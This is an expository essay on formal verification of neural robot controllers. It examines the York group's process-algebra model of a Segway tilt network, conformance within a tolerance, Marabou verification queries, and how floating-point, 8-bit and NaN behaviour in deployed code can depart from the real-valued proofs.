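# Formal models of neural robot controllers and the arithmetic of the deployed network

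## Neural controllers, formal models and computer arithmetic

A neural controller is a trained neural network that turns a robot's sensor values into actuator commands once per control cycle. Researchers have flown quadrotors with such networks, and because a wrong command can crash the machine or hurt someone, some people want a proof about the network as well as test flights. A proof needs a precise mathematical model of the controller. One way to build the model is to write the controller in a process algebra, a mathematical language that describes a system as processes exchanging events, and to use real numbers for all weights and signals. The deployed controller, however, is compiled code that uses 32-bit or sometimes 8-bit numbers, and a proof about the model holds for that code only under conditions that somebody has to check.

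Attala, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software*, replaced the angle controller of a Segway, a two-wheeled robot that has to keep itself upright, with a very small neural network. They report a proof that the network's output stays within 0.085 of the old controller's output for every pair of inputs between 0 and 1. Their model uses real numbers for the inputs and outputs. If the processor on a physical Segway computes in 32-bit numbers, it rounds its results, so its output differs slightly from the one in the proof. The difference is probably tiny next to 0.085, but someone still has to calculate it. The proof also doesn't cover inputs outside the range from 0 to 1, such as an input of 1.3 when the robot hits a kerb.

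### The network and the control cycle

A feed-forward network passes numbers through layers of simple units (neurons, or nodes). Each neuron multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the total. The usual activation function in this field is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which is just max(0, x): it leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. So a neuron with n inputs computes

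y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock's *Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks* gives an example of a neuron with two inputs, both equal to 1, two weights of 0.5 and a bias of 0.75. The neuron outputs 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.75. With a bias of −1.25, the total would be −0.25 and the neuron would output 0.

Training sets the network's weights and biases. If they stay fixed afterwards, the network is a function from n numbers to m numbers. With ReLU, this function is piecewise linear, meaning that the output is an affine function of the inputs as long as no neuron switches between zero and positive output. Tools that prove properties of networks rely heavily on piecewise linearity.

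The controller evaluates that function in every control cycle. The software reads the sensors, rescales the readings to the interval on which the network was trained (normalisation), runs the network, converts the output back into physical units (denormalisation) and sends it to the motors. In *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*, Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues (2025) report timings for a real 1.2 kg quadcopter. Their ReLU network has hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. It takes 15 numbers that describe the state of the vehicle and returns four motor commands. The code runs whenever a new angular velocity arrives, 650 times a second, which allows about 1.5 milliseconds per cycle. The network takes 93.4 microseconds, and the whole loop, including the processing of inputs and outputs, takes 137.6 microseconds. Hegre and colleagues name the processor, a microcontroller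 with a floating-point unit, but they don't give the number format of the weights, which anyone would need to know to apply a proof to their controller.

Other groups have put networks of this size on the small processors that robots already carry. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, flew ten different quadrotors, from 32 g to 2.4 kg, with the same network of 2,084 parameters. It sends commands straight to the motors and uses less than a tenth of the available computing power, even on the weakest of the ten. The network is recurrent, meaning that it carries some numbers over from one cycle to the next, unlike a feed-forward network. Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, tested networks on a physical quadrotor and on a cart that balances a pole. They timed forty of them on a 128 MHz microcontroller, where one evaluation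 took between 10 and 259 microseconds. Their largest plain quadrotor network occupies 7,096 bytes. Its layer sizes imply 1,604 parameters, so the total is consistent with four bytes per parameter, which suggests 32-bit numbers. Practitioners can already download some of this work. *Neural Network Control*, a documentation page of the open-source autopilot PX4, lists two neural modules, including RAPTOR, and labels both experimental.

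### Processes, events and refinement

The Segway proof uses Circus, which extends the process algebra CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes) with richer data but keeps its basic ideas. *RoboChart*, by Miyazawa, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), uses CSP to define the meaning of a diagram language for robot control software, also called RoboChart. They object that roboticists usually design with informal state machines and then make ad hoc adjustments to the deployed code, which leaves no firm connection between the code and the design.

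A CSP process is a pattern of events, and an event is something that happens in an instant, such as the communication of a value. Values travel on channels. If a channel has the name *error*, then error.0.4 is the event in which the value 0.4 passes along it. The notation c?x means "accept any value on channel c and call it x", c!v means "output the value v on channel c", and an arrow means "and then". Two lines are enough for a toy controller:

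```
CONTROL  = error?x → REPLY(x)
REPLY(x) = command!(x/2) → CONTROL
```

CONTROL accepts an error, replies with a command half as large, and starts again. This is the control cycle with everything physical left out.

A trace is a sequence of events that an observer might have recorded up to some moment. The traces of CONTROL include the empty trace, ⟨error.0.4⟩, ⟨error.0.4, command.0.2⟩, and the corresponding sequences for other error values and any number of cycles. A refusal is a set of events that the process will not perform at its current point. Just after error.0.4, CONTROL refuses command.0.3 but does not refuse command.0.2. It also refuses another error, because it must output a command before accepting one.

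Refusals are needed because traces record only what *may* happen. The CSP process Stop, which never does anything, has only the empty trace. Every specification permits that trace, so a controller that does nothing would pass any test based on traces alone. It fails when refusals are also checked, because Stop refuses the sensor reading that the specification requires it to accept.

An implementation refines a specification, written SPEC ⊑ IMPL, when every behaviour of the implementation is also a behaviour of the specification. If the specification permits any command between 0.4x and 0.6x in reply to an error x, then CONTROL refines it, because x/2 always lies in that range. *Formally Verified Animation for RoboChart using Interaction Trees* (Ye, Foster and Woodcock, 2023) explains that what counts as a behaviour depends on the semantic model. It may be traces alone, traces with refusals,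 or traces with refusals and divergence, where a process performs internal events for ever and never responds. The paper also describes FDR, a program that checks refinement automatically by exploring the states of both processes, and whose cluster version can handle about 10¹² states after compression.

A single real-valued channel has infinitely many events, so the model checker FDR cannot enumerate them. Attala and colleagues first avoided this problem by discretising the Segway network, which means letting its signals take only finitely many values. They then used FDR to show that the network and the controller it replaces refine each other. For real numbers they used Isabelle, a theorem prover, which manipulates formulas and doesn't have to enumerate values.

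Plain refinement is too strict for real numbers. If the specification requires the command 0.2 and the network outputs 0.2000001, the resulting trace isn't a trace of the specification, so refinement fails even though the difference would barely affect the motor. The York group therefore proves conformance within ε, which is refinement that allows outputs to be off by at most ε. In the Segway case, ε is 0.085.

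### What a verifier decides

Someone still has to show that the network's outputs are that close for infinitely many inputs. The York group uses a verifier called Marabou for this. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network for all inputs in a set.

The engineer gives the verifier a set of inputs and the negation of the property she wants, and the verifier searches the set for an input that satisfies the negation. "Sat", for satisfiable, means that the verifier found such an input, which it returns as a counterexample to the property. "Unsat" means that no such input exists, so the property holds on the whole set. On large networks, the verifier can also reach its time limit without an answer.

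If both inputs to the neuron with weights of 0.5 and a bias of 0.75 range from 0 to 1, its output can't exceed 1.75. To prove that the output always stays below 1.8, a verifier searches for an input that gives 1.8 or more. No such input exists, so the result is unsat. If the claim is instead that the output stays below 1.7, the result is sat, with both inputs equal to 1 as a possible counterexample. One can do this by hand for one neuron, but networks are harder because every ReLU either passes its total on or outputs zero. The 96 hidden neurons of the quadcopter network above therefore have 2⁹⁶ conceivable on-off patterns, around 8 × 10²⁸. Within each pattern the problem is linear and fairly easy, and a good verifier rules out nearly all of the patterns without looking at them one by one.

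The small query's unsat result applies only to the verified range, which is the set of inputs over which someone has proved the property. If both inputs are 1.2, the neuron outputs 1.95, which is above 1.8, but the result is still correct because 1.2 is outside that range. The result also applies only to the function that the engineer typed in. Cao and colleagues similarly note that compressing a network after verification invalidates any guarantee the original had.

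Cao and colleagues give a weaker, statistical guarantee rather than a proof for all inputs. They simulated randomly drawn scenarios until they could claim, with 99% confidence, that at most 1% of scenarios end in a safety violation or in performance below a stated bound. One family of their quadrotor controllers, which adds the output of a network to that of a fixed linear controller, passed this test at every network size they tried. The best controller of that family then crashed the real quadrotor, both at 50 and at 100 cycles per second. They attribute the crashes to differences between the simulated vehicle and the real one, which seems right, since the same controllers did well in a more faithful simulation. As far as anyone can tell, rounding played no part. Arithmetic is therefore only one of several gaps between model and robot, though it is one we can bound.

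### Numbers on a computer

Most processors follow the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation. The 32-bit format, binary32, has a sign, an exponent and 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. The 64-bit format, binary64, has 53 significant binary digits, or about sixteen decimal ones. Many ordinary numbers, such as 0.1, can't be represented exactly in either format. The closest binary32 number to 0.1 is roughly 0.1000000015.

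When the exact result of an operation doesn't fit, the processor rounds it to the nearest number that does. The standard way to describe this is

computed result = exact result × (1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u,

where u is the unit roundoff, the largest relative error of one correctly rounded operation. It is 2⁻²⁴, about 6 × 10⁻⁸, in binary32, and 2⁻⁵³, about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, in binary64. The formula holds barring overflow (a result too large for the format, which in binary32 means beyond about 3.4 × 10³⁸) and underflow (a result so close to zero that the format runs out of digits for it).

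Because the processor rounds each result, addition on a computer is not associative, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). Take a = 100,000,000, b = −100,000,000 and c = 1 in binary32. Then (a + b) + c is 0 + 1 = 1. In a + (b + c), the sum b + c should be −99,999,999, but binary32 numbers of that size lie 8 apart, so the processor rounds it to −100,000,000, and adding a gives 0. The effect is normally far smaller. In binary64, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 prints as 0.6000000000000001 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) as 0.6. But a neuron mostly computes one long sum, and compilers and libraries are often free to choose the order of the additions, so two builds of the same network can output different numbers for the same input.

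Engineers who need to save memory or run a network faster often quantise it, usually to 8-bit integers. There are only 256 such integers, commonly −128 to 127, and each represents its own value multiplied by a scale factor. For example, a scale factor of 1/127, or about 0.0079, covers the interval from −1 to 1. The value 0.3 then becomes the integer 38, which represents 0.2992. The step between neighbouring values is the same everywhere, so the error can reach 0.0039 for small values as well as large ones, and a signal of 0.003 becomes 0. The spacing of floating-point numbers, by contrast, shrinks as the numbers get smaller. For values near 1, the worst error of this 8-bit format is some 66,000 times the unit roundoff of binary32.

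Floating-point formats also include positive and negative infinity and NaN, "not a number". The processor normally returns an infinity after an overflow, such as 3 × 10³⁸ + 3 × 10³⁸ in binary32, or when it divides a nonzero number by zero. It returns NaN for an operation with no sensible answer, such as 0/0 or infinity minus infinity. Arithmetic with a NaN gives another NaN, so one bad reading can affect a motor command. "Less than", "greater than" and "equal to" are all false when one side is a NaN, even when both sides are the same NaN. The real numbers contain neither infinity nor NaN, so a process whose channels carry real numbers has no event for a NaN from a sensor, and no trace of the model contains one.

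## Reading the process-algebra model

A proof about a neural controller applies to one particular mathematical model, so anyone relying on the proof has to know what that model contains. For the Segway, it consists of a few small processes that multiply and add numbers and pass them to one another. These processes are part of a larger model of the robot's control software, which determines what the network's inputs and output mean.

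### The Segway module

In RoboChart, a module represents the whole control software of a robot. It consists of a robotic platform, which lists the sensor events and motor operations that the hardware offers, and one or more controllers that run in parallel. The platform leaves out nearly everything else about the hardware. *Verified Simulation for Robotics* (Cavalcanti, Sampaio and colleagues, 2019) models a small robot whose platform represents an entire sensor with one event, *obstacle*, which occurs when the robot gets close to something. The Segway's platform in *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components* (Attala, 2023) is just as sparse. It has six events, for the tilt angle, three gyroscope readings and the velocities of the two wheels, plus operations that set the motor speeds and switch interrupts on and off.

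Three PID controllers keep the Segway balanced. A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller computes a command from an error, the running total of that error and its rate of change. One of the three corrects the tilt, another the speed and another the rotation. The tilt controller, AnglePID, doesn't use the running total, so in spite of its name it is a proportional-derivative controller. Its formula is

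output = P × tilt + D × rate of tilt,

where P and D are constants.

A state machine named BalanceSTM connects these controllers to the sensors and motors. In every control cycle it reads the tilt and the gyroscope, sends both numbers to AnglePID and receives the result. Every few cycles it does the same with the speed and rotation controllers. It then sets the right motor to the sum of the three results, and the left motor to the sum of the tilt and speed results minus the rotation result. Any error in the tilt controller's output is therefore added in full to both motor commands.

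The York group replaced AnglePID with a network, AnglePIDANN, connected to the same events. The network receives the tilt as *anewError* and its rate of change as *adiff*, and outputs its result as *angleOutputE*. Attala notes that a network trained on all five inputs could replace all three controllers, but the aim was to see how a network fits into a larger system, and one replacement is enough for that. Because the rest of the module is unchanged, the group can carry over properties of the complete software. In their 2023 paper, Attala and colleagues proved that if P is nonzero and every other PID constant is zero, both motor speeds in the original module equal P times the measured tilt, as long as the tilt lies between −maxAngle and maxAngle. They get the same result with the network in place, up to a tolerance.

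The limit maxAngle comes from a guard in BalanceSTM. Beyond that angle the Segway can't recover its balance, so BalanceSTM sets both motor speeds to zero and checks again in the next cycle. The guard tests the tilt reading, not the network's output, so if the network produced an absurd number while the Segway was nearly upright, BalanceSTM would add that number to the motor commands. The guard also doesn't test the gyroscope reading, which is the network's other input.

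### The network in numbers

AnglePIDANN has one hidden neuron and one output neuron. With x₁ for the normalised tilt and x₂ for its normalised rate of change, the weights and biases in the thesis give

h = max(0, 1.22838x₁ + 0.132874x₂ + 0.125424)

y = max(0, 0.744636h − 0.107753).

For x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, the hidden neuron outputs 0.61419 + 0.066437 + 0.125424 = 0.806051. The output neuron multiplies this by 0.744636, which gives about 0.6002, and subtracts 0.107753 to get about 0.4925.

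A network this small is easy to understand completely. All the numbers in the first line are positive, so for inputs between 0 and 1 the hidden neuron never switches off. The output neuron is off only in a small triangle near the origin, where x₁ is below 0.0157 and x₂ is below 0.1451. That is roughly a thousandth of the unit square. Everywhere else in the square, the two lines collapse into one:

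y = 0.9147x₁ + 0.0989x₂ − 0.0144.

Training has thus reproduced the form of the old controller, a multiple of the tilt plus a multiple of its rate, with a small negative offset. The output ranges from 0 to 0.9993, reaching its maximum when both inputs are 1.

Attala keeps the parameters in a text file and allows at most seven decimal places per number, to suit 32-bit hardware. Binary32 still can't represent them exactly. For example, the mathematical model uses 1.22838, but a controller that stores its weights in binary32 uses the closest binary32 number, which is about 1.22837996.

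### From neurons to processes

The 2025 semantics of Attala and colleagues models every connection, neuron and layer as an "action", the Circus term for a small process within a larger one. The actions communicate on two internal channels, layerRes and nodeOut. layerRes carries results between layers, so layerRes.1.1 is the output of the first neuron in layer 1, and layerRes.0.1 and layerRes.0.2 are the network's two inputs. nodeOut carries weighted inputs inside a neuron.

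For the Segway's hidden neuron, the definitions come to this:

```
Edge1    = layerRes.0.1?x → nodeOut.1.1.1!(1.22838 · x)  → Skip
Edge2    = layerRes.0.2?x → nodeOut.1.1.2!(0.132874 · x) → Skip

Collator = nodeOut.1.1.1?a → nodeOut.1.1.2?b →
           layerRes.1.1!relu(((0 + a) + b) + 0.125424) → Skip
```

Each edge accepts one input, multiplies it by its weight, outputs the product and terminates successfully (written Skip). The collator starts from zero, adds the products as they arrive, adds the bias, applies ReLU and outputs the result. In the general definition, the collator calls itself once per input and passes along the running sum, so the same definition works for a neuron with any number of inputs.

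A neuron runs its edges one after another, in parallel with the collator. Parallel processes must perform their shared events together. When an edge outputs a product on nodeOut, the collator receives it in the same instant, and each must wait until the other is ready. The neurons of a layer also run in parallel and share the events of the previous layer, so a single event on layerRes.1.1 delivers its value to every neuron in layer 2 at once. When the output layer has finished, the whole network starts again and keeps nothing from the previous cycle.

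A further process, the interpreter, connects the network to the rest of the software. It accepts the tilt and its rate in either order, normalises each of them, and passes them on as layerRes.0.1 and layerRes.0.2. When the output arrives on layerRes.2.1, the interpreter denormalises it and sends it out as *angleOutputE*. Both conversions use the same function, which Attala and colleagues describe as scaling a value from one range to another, without any mention of clipping. The usual linear formula for moving x from the range [a, b] to the range [c, d] is

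c + (x − a)(d − c)/(b − a).

A model is valid only if the maximum of each range is strictly greater than its minimum, which rules out division by zero.

Suppose the tilt ranges from −30 to 30 degrees, the range of the gyroscope reading is also symmetric about zero, and motor commands range from −100 to 100. An upright, motionless Segway has a tilt and a rate of 0, and the interpreter turns both into 0.5. The network then outputs 0.4925, which the interpreter turns into a command of about −1.5, whereas the old controller would have output 0. The network's last operation is ReLU, so it never outputs a negative number, but it can still drive the wheels backwards because the interpreter maps every output below 0.5 to a negative command.

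The last step is hiding, which in CSP and Circus makes a set of events internal, so they still happen but no other process can observe or take part in them. The York semantics hides *nodeOut* inside each neuron and *layerRes* around the whole network. An outside observer then sees a controller that accepts *anewError* and *adiff* in either order, offers exactly one value on *angleOutputE*, and starts over. The controller also stops when the rest of the software stops, through an event named *terminate*.

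Without the hiding, one cycle with both normalised inputs equal to 0.5 looks like this:

| Event on channel | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| layerRes.0.1 | 0.5 | normalised tilt |
| nodeOut.1.1.1 | 0.61419 | 1.22838 × 0.5 |
| layerRes.0.2 | 0.5 | normalised rate of tilt |
| nodeOut.1.1.2 | 0.066437 | 0.132874 × 0.5 |
| layerRes.1.1 | 0.806051 | both products plus the bias 0.125424, then ReLU |
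| nodeOut.2.1.1 | 0.600214592436 | 0.744636 × 0.806051 |
| layerRes.2.1 | 0.492461592436 | the product plus the bias −0.107753, then ReLU |

The last two values have twelve decimal places because they are exact. No binary floating-point number of any length equals 0.492461592436, so a deployed controller can only approximate the event in the last row.

The 2023 semantics of Attala and colleagues differs in some details. It has no interpreter, so the model starts from normalised inputs. Its edges, which it calls NodeIn, run independently instead of in sequence, and its collator accepts the products from last to first. NodeIn also reads the previous layer's output number n, where n is the number of the neuron itself. This must be a misprint, and the 2025 version corrects it to the number of the connection. Taken literally, the 2023 definition would make the Segway's hidden neuron read the tilt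 twice and never read its rate. Testing a network rebuilt from the 2023 paper at (0.5, 0.5) won't reveal the error, because the two inputs are equal. At (1, 0), the hidden neuron should output 1.353804, but the literal reading gives 1.486678.

### Which numbers the processes carry

None of these definitions specifies what kind of number travels on the channels. The 2023 paper deliberately leaves this open, using a type named Value and mentioning floating-point, integer and binary values as possibilities. The symbols + and × have no definite meaning until someone chooses a type, and the York group made a different choice for nearly every tool.

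| Stage | Number system | Use |
|---|---|---|
| FDR (model checker) | a finite set of values | comparing the network's events with those of the old controller |
| Isabelle (theorem prover) | real numbers | theorems that reduce conformance to inequalities about the network |
| Marabou (verifier) | not stated; probably binary64 | proving those inequalities for inputs from 0 to 1 |
| Java simulation | binary64 | running the processes |
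| C++ version | binary32 | checking the simulation |

FDR didn't examine the trained network, so the FDR row deserves some caution. In the discretised example that Attala prints, every weight is 1 and every bias is 0, so the network just adds its inputs, and inputs of 1 and 0 give an output of 1. The old controller also adds its inputs if P and D are both 1. The check can still catch a deadlock, a missing output or a wrongly connected channel, but it provides no information about trained weights such as 1.22838.

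In Isabelle, every signal has the type *real*, and this is the model that the York theorems are about.

The Marabou row is the least certain. Neither York paper gives the number format Marabou uses. Verifiers of this kind normally use binary64 because exact arithmetic is much slower, so Marabou's "unsat" probably comes from rounded calculations about a network that the theorems treat as exact. Rounding is unlikely to affect the result for a network with five parameters, but the Isabelle theorems do not rule this out.

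Only the C++ version uses the number format that a small robot's processor would probably use, and nobody has proved anything about that version. Attala compared it with the Java simulation and a Python version on test inputs and found only tiny differences.

### The order of internal events

A processor may evaluate the neurons of a layer in any order, or several at a time. The 2023 semantics allows for this by letting inputs arrive in any order and the neurons of a layer run independently. Attala and colleagues report a proof that every order gives the same outputs once the internal events are hidden.

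They start from the fact that the network process is deterministic. Hiding the communications between neurons introduces no nondeterminism, so the order of the internal events can't affect what an observer sees. They add a wrapper process that accepts inputs in any order but passes them to the network in a fixed order, and find that the outputs don't change. They conclude that parallelisation is a valid implementation strategy, and that a simpler, sequential model is sufficient for the proofs that follow.

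In the thesis, Attala wrote a fully sequential version of the network and used FDR to show that it is equivalent to the parallel version, once an extra process has put the parallel version's events in ascending order. The check succeeded "for a variety of input and layer sizes", which is decent evidence but doesn't prove equivalence for networks of every size. FDR also works with a finite set of values, on which addition is presumably exact, so the check involved no rounding.

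The result is still believable, because every collator adds its products in one fixed order (last to first in 2023, first to last in 2025) and adds the bias at the end. Each addition therefore has the same two operands and the same result, whichever neuron runs first. Running whole neurons in parallel is thus safe in any number format, including binary32, provided that each neuron does its own sum in the prescribed order.

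The conclusion about parallel implementation sounds broader than that, but the proof doesn't cover a program that changes the order in which a neuron's products are added. Attala's own Java simulation is such a program, because its collator receives all the products on a single channel and accepts them in any order. The simulation also departs from the model in how it passes results to the next layer. Events in the Java library join only two processes, so each collator sends a separate copy of its result to each neuron that needs it. Attala checked this change in FDR for three senders and three receivers and found the two versions equivalent, but reports no such check in the thesis for the order of the products.

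Over the reals, the products add up to the same total in any order. Floating-point addition isn't associative, but a + b and b + a are still equal, so the order of two products doesn't matter as long as the bias is added last. Three products can give up to three different sums, depending on which product arrives last. With n products, there are n!/2 orders that could give different sums, which is more than 650 billion for a neuron with 15 inputs, as in the first layer of the quadcopter network. Most of these orders will give the same sum, but floating-point arithmetic doesn't guarantee that all of them will.

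A neuron with inputs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, all weights equal to 1 and a bias of −0.6 outputs 0 in real arithmetic. In binary64, it outputs about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ if it adds the products from first to last, and 0 if it adds them from last to first. The Java collator can add them in either order, depending on which edge delivers its product first, so two runs with identical inputs can give different outputs.

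This also breaks the first step of the York argument. If Value is a floating-point type and the collator accepts products in any order, then hiding nodeOut does introduce nondeterminism. The neuron sometimes offers 0 and refuses 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ and sometimes does the reverse, and the observer can't see why. To repair the argument, one can fix the order of every sum in the deployed code or make the tolerance large enough to cover the differences.

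The Segway network has at most two products per neuron, so their order doesn't affect the result as long as the bias is added last. Many programs start with the bias, however, and then the order of the products matters in the hidden neuron. In binary32, with both inputs equal to 1, adding the products and then the bias gives h = 1.4866780. Starting with the bias and adding the products from last to first gives 1.4866779, which is one binary32 step lower. The two programs output 0.99928099 and 0.99928087. The difference is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, or roughly one part in 700,000 of the 0.085 that the York proof allows. This is too small to matter for the Segway, but the difference could be significant in a neuron with hundreds of inputs and large products of opposite sign, and the York ordering result does not rule that out.

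### What the model leaves out

Rounding is the most obvious omission, since every operation in the Isabelle model is exact. The model also has no largest number. This makes no practical difference to the Segway in binary32, because the hidden neuron overflows only for inputs around 10³⁸. In 8-bit integers, it can matter for inputs as small as 1. With a scale factor of 1/127 and both inputs equal to 1, the hidden neuron's value of 1.486678 would need the integer 189. Code that limits the integer to 127 stores 127, which represents 1, and the network outputs about 0.637 instead of 0.999. Code that lets the integer wrap around stores −67, ReLU turns it into 0, and the network outputs 0. An engineer who had checked the range of h would choose a larger scale factor, but nothing in the process-algebra model indicates that the range needs checking.

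NaN is more worrying because it can get past the motor-stop guard. Suppose the gyroscope delivers a NaN while the tilt reading is normal. The guard tests only the tilt, so the motors stay on. The hidden neuron's sum is NaN, and the outcome depends on how ReLU is coded. The code "if x is greater than 0 then x, otherwise 0" returns 0 for NaN, because every comparison with NaN is false. The output neuron then computes −0.107753, which ReLU also turns into 0, and denormalisation turns 0 into the lowest command in the range. If the range is −100 to 100, as in the example above, the tilt controller commands full power in one direction from a Segway that may be standing upright. The code "if x is less than 0 then 0, otherwise x" returns NaN, which carries through to the motor commands. The two versions of ReLU are the same function on the real numbers, so no proof about the model can distinguish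 them.

If the tilt sensor returns NaN, the outcome also depends on how the guard is written. The motors will stop if the code sets their speeds only when the tilt is within the limits, but they will keep running if the code stops them only when the tilt is beyond either limit.

The network's process has no timing either. RoboChart can express time, but Attala puts all timing outside the network, in BalanceSTM, which waits for some period between zero and a fixed budget while the tilt controller runs. Cavalcanti and colleagues explain that robot simulations idealise timing by assuming that reading the sensors, computing and writing to the motors take no time, and that nothing then happens until the next cycle. This assumption is nearly true for networks as small as these, but someone still has to measure the time on the actual processor, because the proof about values would hold even for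 a controller that took a minute to respond.

Finally, the model leaves out the Segway's physics. The module replaces the physical robot, which control engineers call the plant, with events that can carry any values in any cycle. Attala and colleagues contrast their approach with the more common use of hybrid automata, which combine the physics, the robot and the software in a single model and can support claims about motion. Their result only compares two pieces of software, so it does not show whether the old controller keeps the Segway upright, or whether it would still do so with an error of up to 0.085 in every cycle.

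## Stating the claim with a tolerance

The York group trained its network to imitate the old tilt controller, AnglePID, and the imitation is good but not exact. Write N(x₁, x₂) for the network's output and F(x₁, x₂) = P·x₁ + D·x₂ for the old controller's, with all values normalised. Outside the small triangle in which the network outputs 0, the two differ by

N − F = (0.9147 − P)x₁ + (0.0989 − D)x₂ − 0.0144.

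No choice of P and D makes this difference zero everywhere, because the constant term remains. At best, the two controllers agree along a line through the unit square, so plain refinement fails. More training might shrink the difference but would almost certainly not remove it, so an engineer who wants a proof needs a weaker claim.

### Conformance within ε

The weaker claim is that the network accepts the same inputs, performs its events in the same order, never refuses an event that the old controller would have to offer, and outputs values within ε of the old ones. In their 2025 paper, Attala and colleagues express this by loosening the specification. For a specification S and a set of channels c, the process Approx ε c S behaves like S, except that whenever S could communicate a value on one of those channels, Approx ε c S can communicate any value up to ε away from it. An implementation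 I conforms to S if it refines the looser process:

I conf(ε, c) S if and only if (Approx ε c S) ⊑ I.

Suppose P + D = 1 and both inputs are 0.5. The old controller then outputs 0.5, and with ε = 0.085 the looser specification permits anything from 0.415 to 0.585. The network outputs 0.4925, which is within this range. The set c contains only the output channel, so the tolerance does not apply to the inputs. A network would fail for every ε if it output a command before reading the rate of tilt, or if it read both inputs and then output nothing.

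Attala's thesis defines the same idea directly on traces and refusals, except that deviations must lie strictly between −ε and ε. The definition allows ε = 0, but then no deviation qualifies, not even zero, so a controller doesn't conform to itself. The 2025 version permits deviations of exactly ε, and for ε = 0 it is the same as plain refinement.

Conformance bounds the error at each input separately. A network could therefore output F + 0.085 for one input and F − 0.085 for an almost identical one, a swing of 0.17, and still conform. The Segway network is too simple to do this, but a larger one might, and a proof of conformance wouldn't reveal it.

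### From processes to an inequality

Nobody wants to prove conformance by reasoning about traces and refusals for every new network. The first theorem of Attala and colleagues reduces the task to arithmetic. It covers specifications that read all their inputs, then produce all their outputs, then start again and remember nothing. A predicate p states which outputs y the specification permits for which inputs x. The theorem requires that

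|denorm(Nᵢ(norm(x))) − yᵢ| ≤ ε

for all inputs x, all outputs y that p permits for x, and every output number i. If this holds, the network's process conforms to the specification within ε. The events of such a network always follow the same pattern, so only the values remain to be compared.

For AnglePID, p is the condition y = P·x₁ + D·x₂. (The 2025 text multiplies the two terms at one point, but this must be a misprint, because AnglePID adds them.) AnglePID permits exactly one output for each input. When a specification permits several outputs for an input, the theorem requires more than conformance does. For example, if a specification allows any command between 0.4 and 0.6, a network that outputs 0.5 conforms to it even with ε = 0. But the inequality must hold for every permitted value, including 0.4 and 0.6, so ε must be at least 0.1.

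The theorem's inequality is in physical units, but the Segway's ε of 0.085 is in normalised units. If motor commands range from −100 to 100, denormalisation multiplies every difference by 200, so 0.085 becomes 17, which is a fairly generous tolerance.

A second result, from the 2023 paper by Attala and colleagues, allows exact refinement and conformance in one argument:

if P ⊑ Q and R conf(ε) Q, then R conf(ε) P.

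Here P, Q and R are processes. The group needed this because AnglePID was originally part of a larger controller. They first extracted it by exact refinement, then replaced it with the network, and only the replacement used any tolerance.

The deployed controller needs a second tolerance because its code rounds, so it doesn't refine the network model, for the same reason that the network doesn't refine AnglePID. If the code refined the network model exactly, it would also refine the looser specification, and the tolerance of 0.085 would apply to it too.

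### What "unsat" proves

In the 2025 version, Attala and colleagues require bounded inputs and a monotonic F to prove the inequality with Marabou. The argument below holds only if F never falls as either input rises, so P and D must not be negative. The group divides the range from 0 to 1 into 100 intervals and sets ε = 0.085 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

One interval for each input gives a small square, or cell. Within a cell, F is lowest where both inputs are smallest and highest at the opposite corner. Call these two values F_low and F_high. Marabou then searches the cell for an input x with

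N(x) ≥ F_low + ε + δ or N(x) ≤ F_high − ε − δ.

The negation of "the error is at most ε" is "the error is greater than ε", which is a strict inequality, and Marabou accepts only non-strict ones. The group therefore adds a small number δ and searches for errors of at least ε + δ.

What an unsat result proves takes two steps to derive. If no such input exists, every x in the cell satisfies

F_high − ε − δ < N(x) < F_low + ε + δ.

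F(x) lies between F_low and F_high, so N(x) is less than F(x) + ε + δ and greater than F(x) − ε − δ. Hence |N(x) − F(x)| < ε + δ, which is 0.085001 for the Segway. The query could miss an error of 0.0850005, so it doesn't establish conformance within 0.085. Running it with ε = 0.084999 would. The difference has no practical importance for a Segway, but anyone who adds up tolerances should start from ε + δ rather than ε.

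The 2023 paper by Attala and colleagues compares the output with the other corner in each case. Marabou searches for an x with

N(x) ≤ F_low − ε or N(x) ≥ F_high + ε.

Here unsat proves less. The following is a derivation from the printed formulas, not something the group reports. Let V = F_high − F_low be the amount by which the specification varies over the cell. If the search fails, then

N(x) < F_high + ε = F_low + V + ε ≤ F(x) + V + ε,

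and in the same way N(x) > F(x) − V − ε. The error is therefore below ε + V, not below ε.

For cells 0.01 wide, V = 0.01(P + D). P + D is the old controller's output when both inputs are 1. The network outputs 0.9993 there, so if the two outputs are within 0.085 of each other, P + D is between about 0.914 and 1.084, and V is about 0.01. With the same ε and the same cells, the 2023 query would therefore prove a bound of roughly 0.095.

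The slack comes from a step labelled "propositional logic" in the proof in Attala's thesis. The step replaces F(x) with its values at the corners, which weakens the condition. The thesis prints two versions of the condition. In the statement of the lemma, both inequalities use the lower corner, so the upper bound on N(x) is correct but the lower bound still has the slack of V. The thesis also uses c for both the number of intervals and their width, so 100 intervals would each be 100 wide. The width was presumably meant to be 1/c.

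Counterexamples also mean different things in the two encodings. A counterexample that Marabou finds with the 2023 query is a point where the network's error is at least ε, so it is worth retraining the network on it, as Attala and colleagues suggest. A counterexample to the 2025 query may be a false alarm, because N(x) can be well above F_low without being well above F(x), so it makes sense to calculate N(x) − F(x) at that point before changing anything. Smaller cells remove false alarms. If the network's largest true error is e, the 2025 query is sure to return unsat once e + V is less than ε + δ, which is why a smaller ε needs more intervals.

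### How many cells?

With 100 intervals for each of two inputs, a full grid has 10,000 cells. The 2023 paper states that every pair of intervals needs its own check. But the query that Attala and colleagues print in 2025 uses a single index i for the inputs, the intervals and the corner values of F. Taken literally, this could mean that both inputs always lie in the same interval, which would cover only the 100 cells along the diagonal, or 1% of the grid. That reading seems unlikely given the earlier paper, but the printed formula doesn't settle whether the group checked all 10,000 cells.

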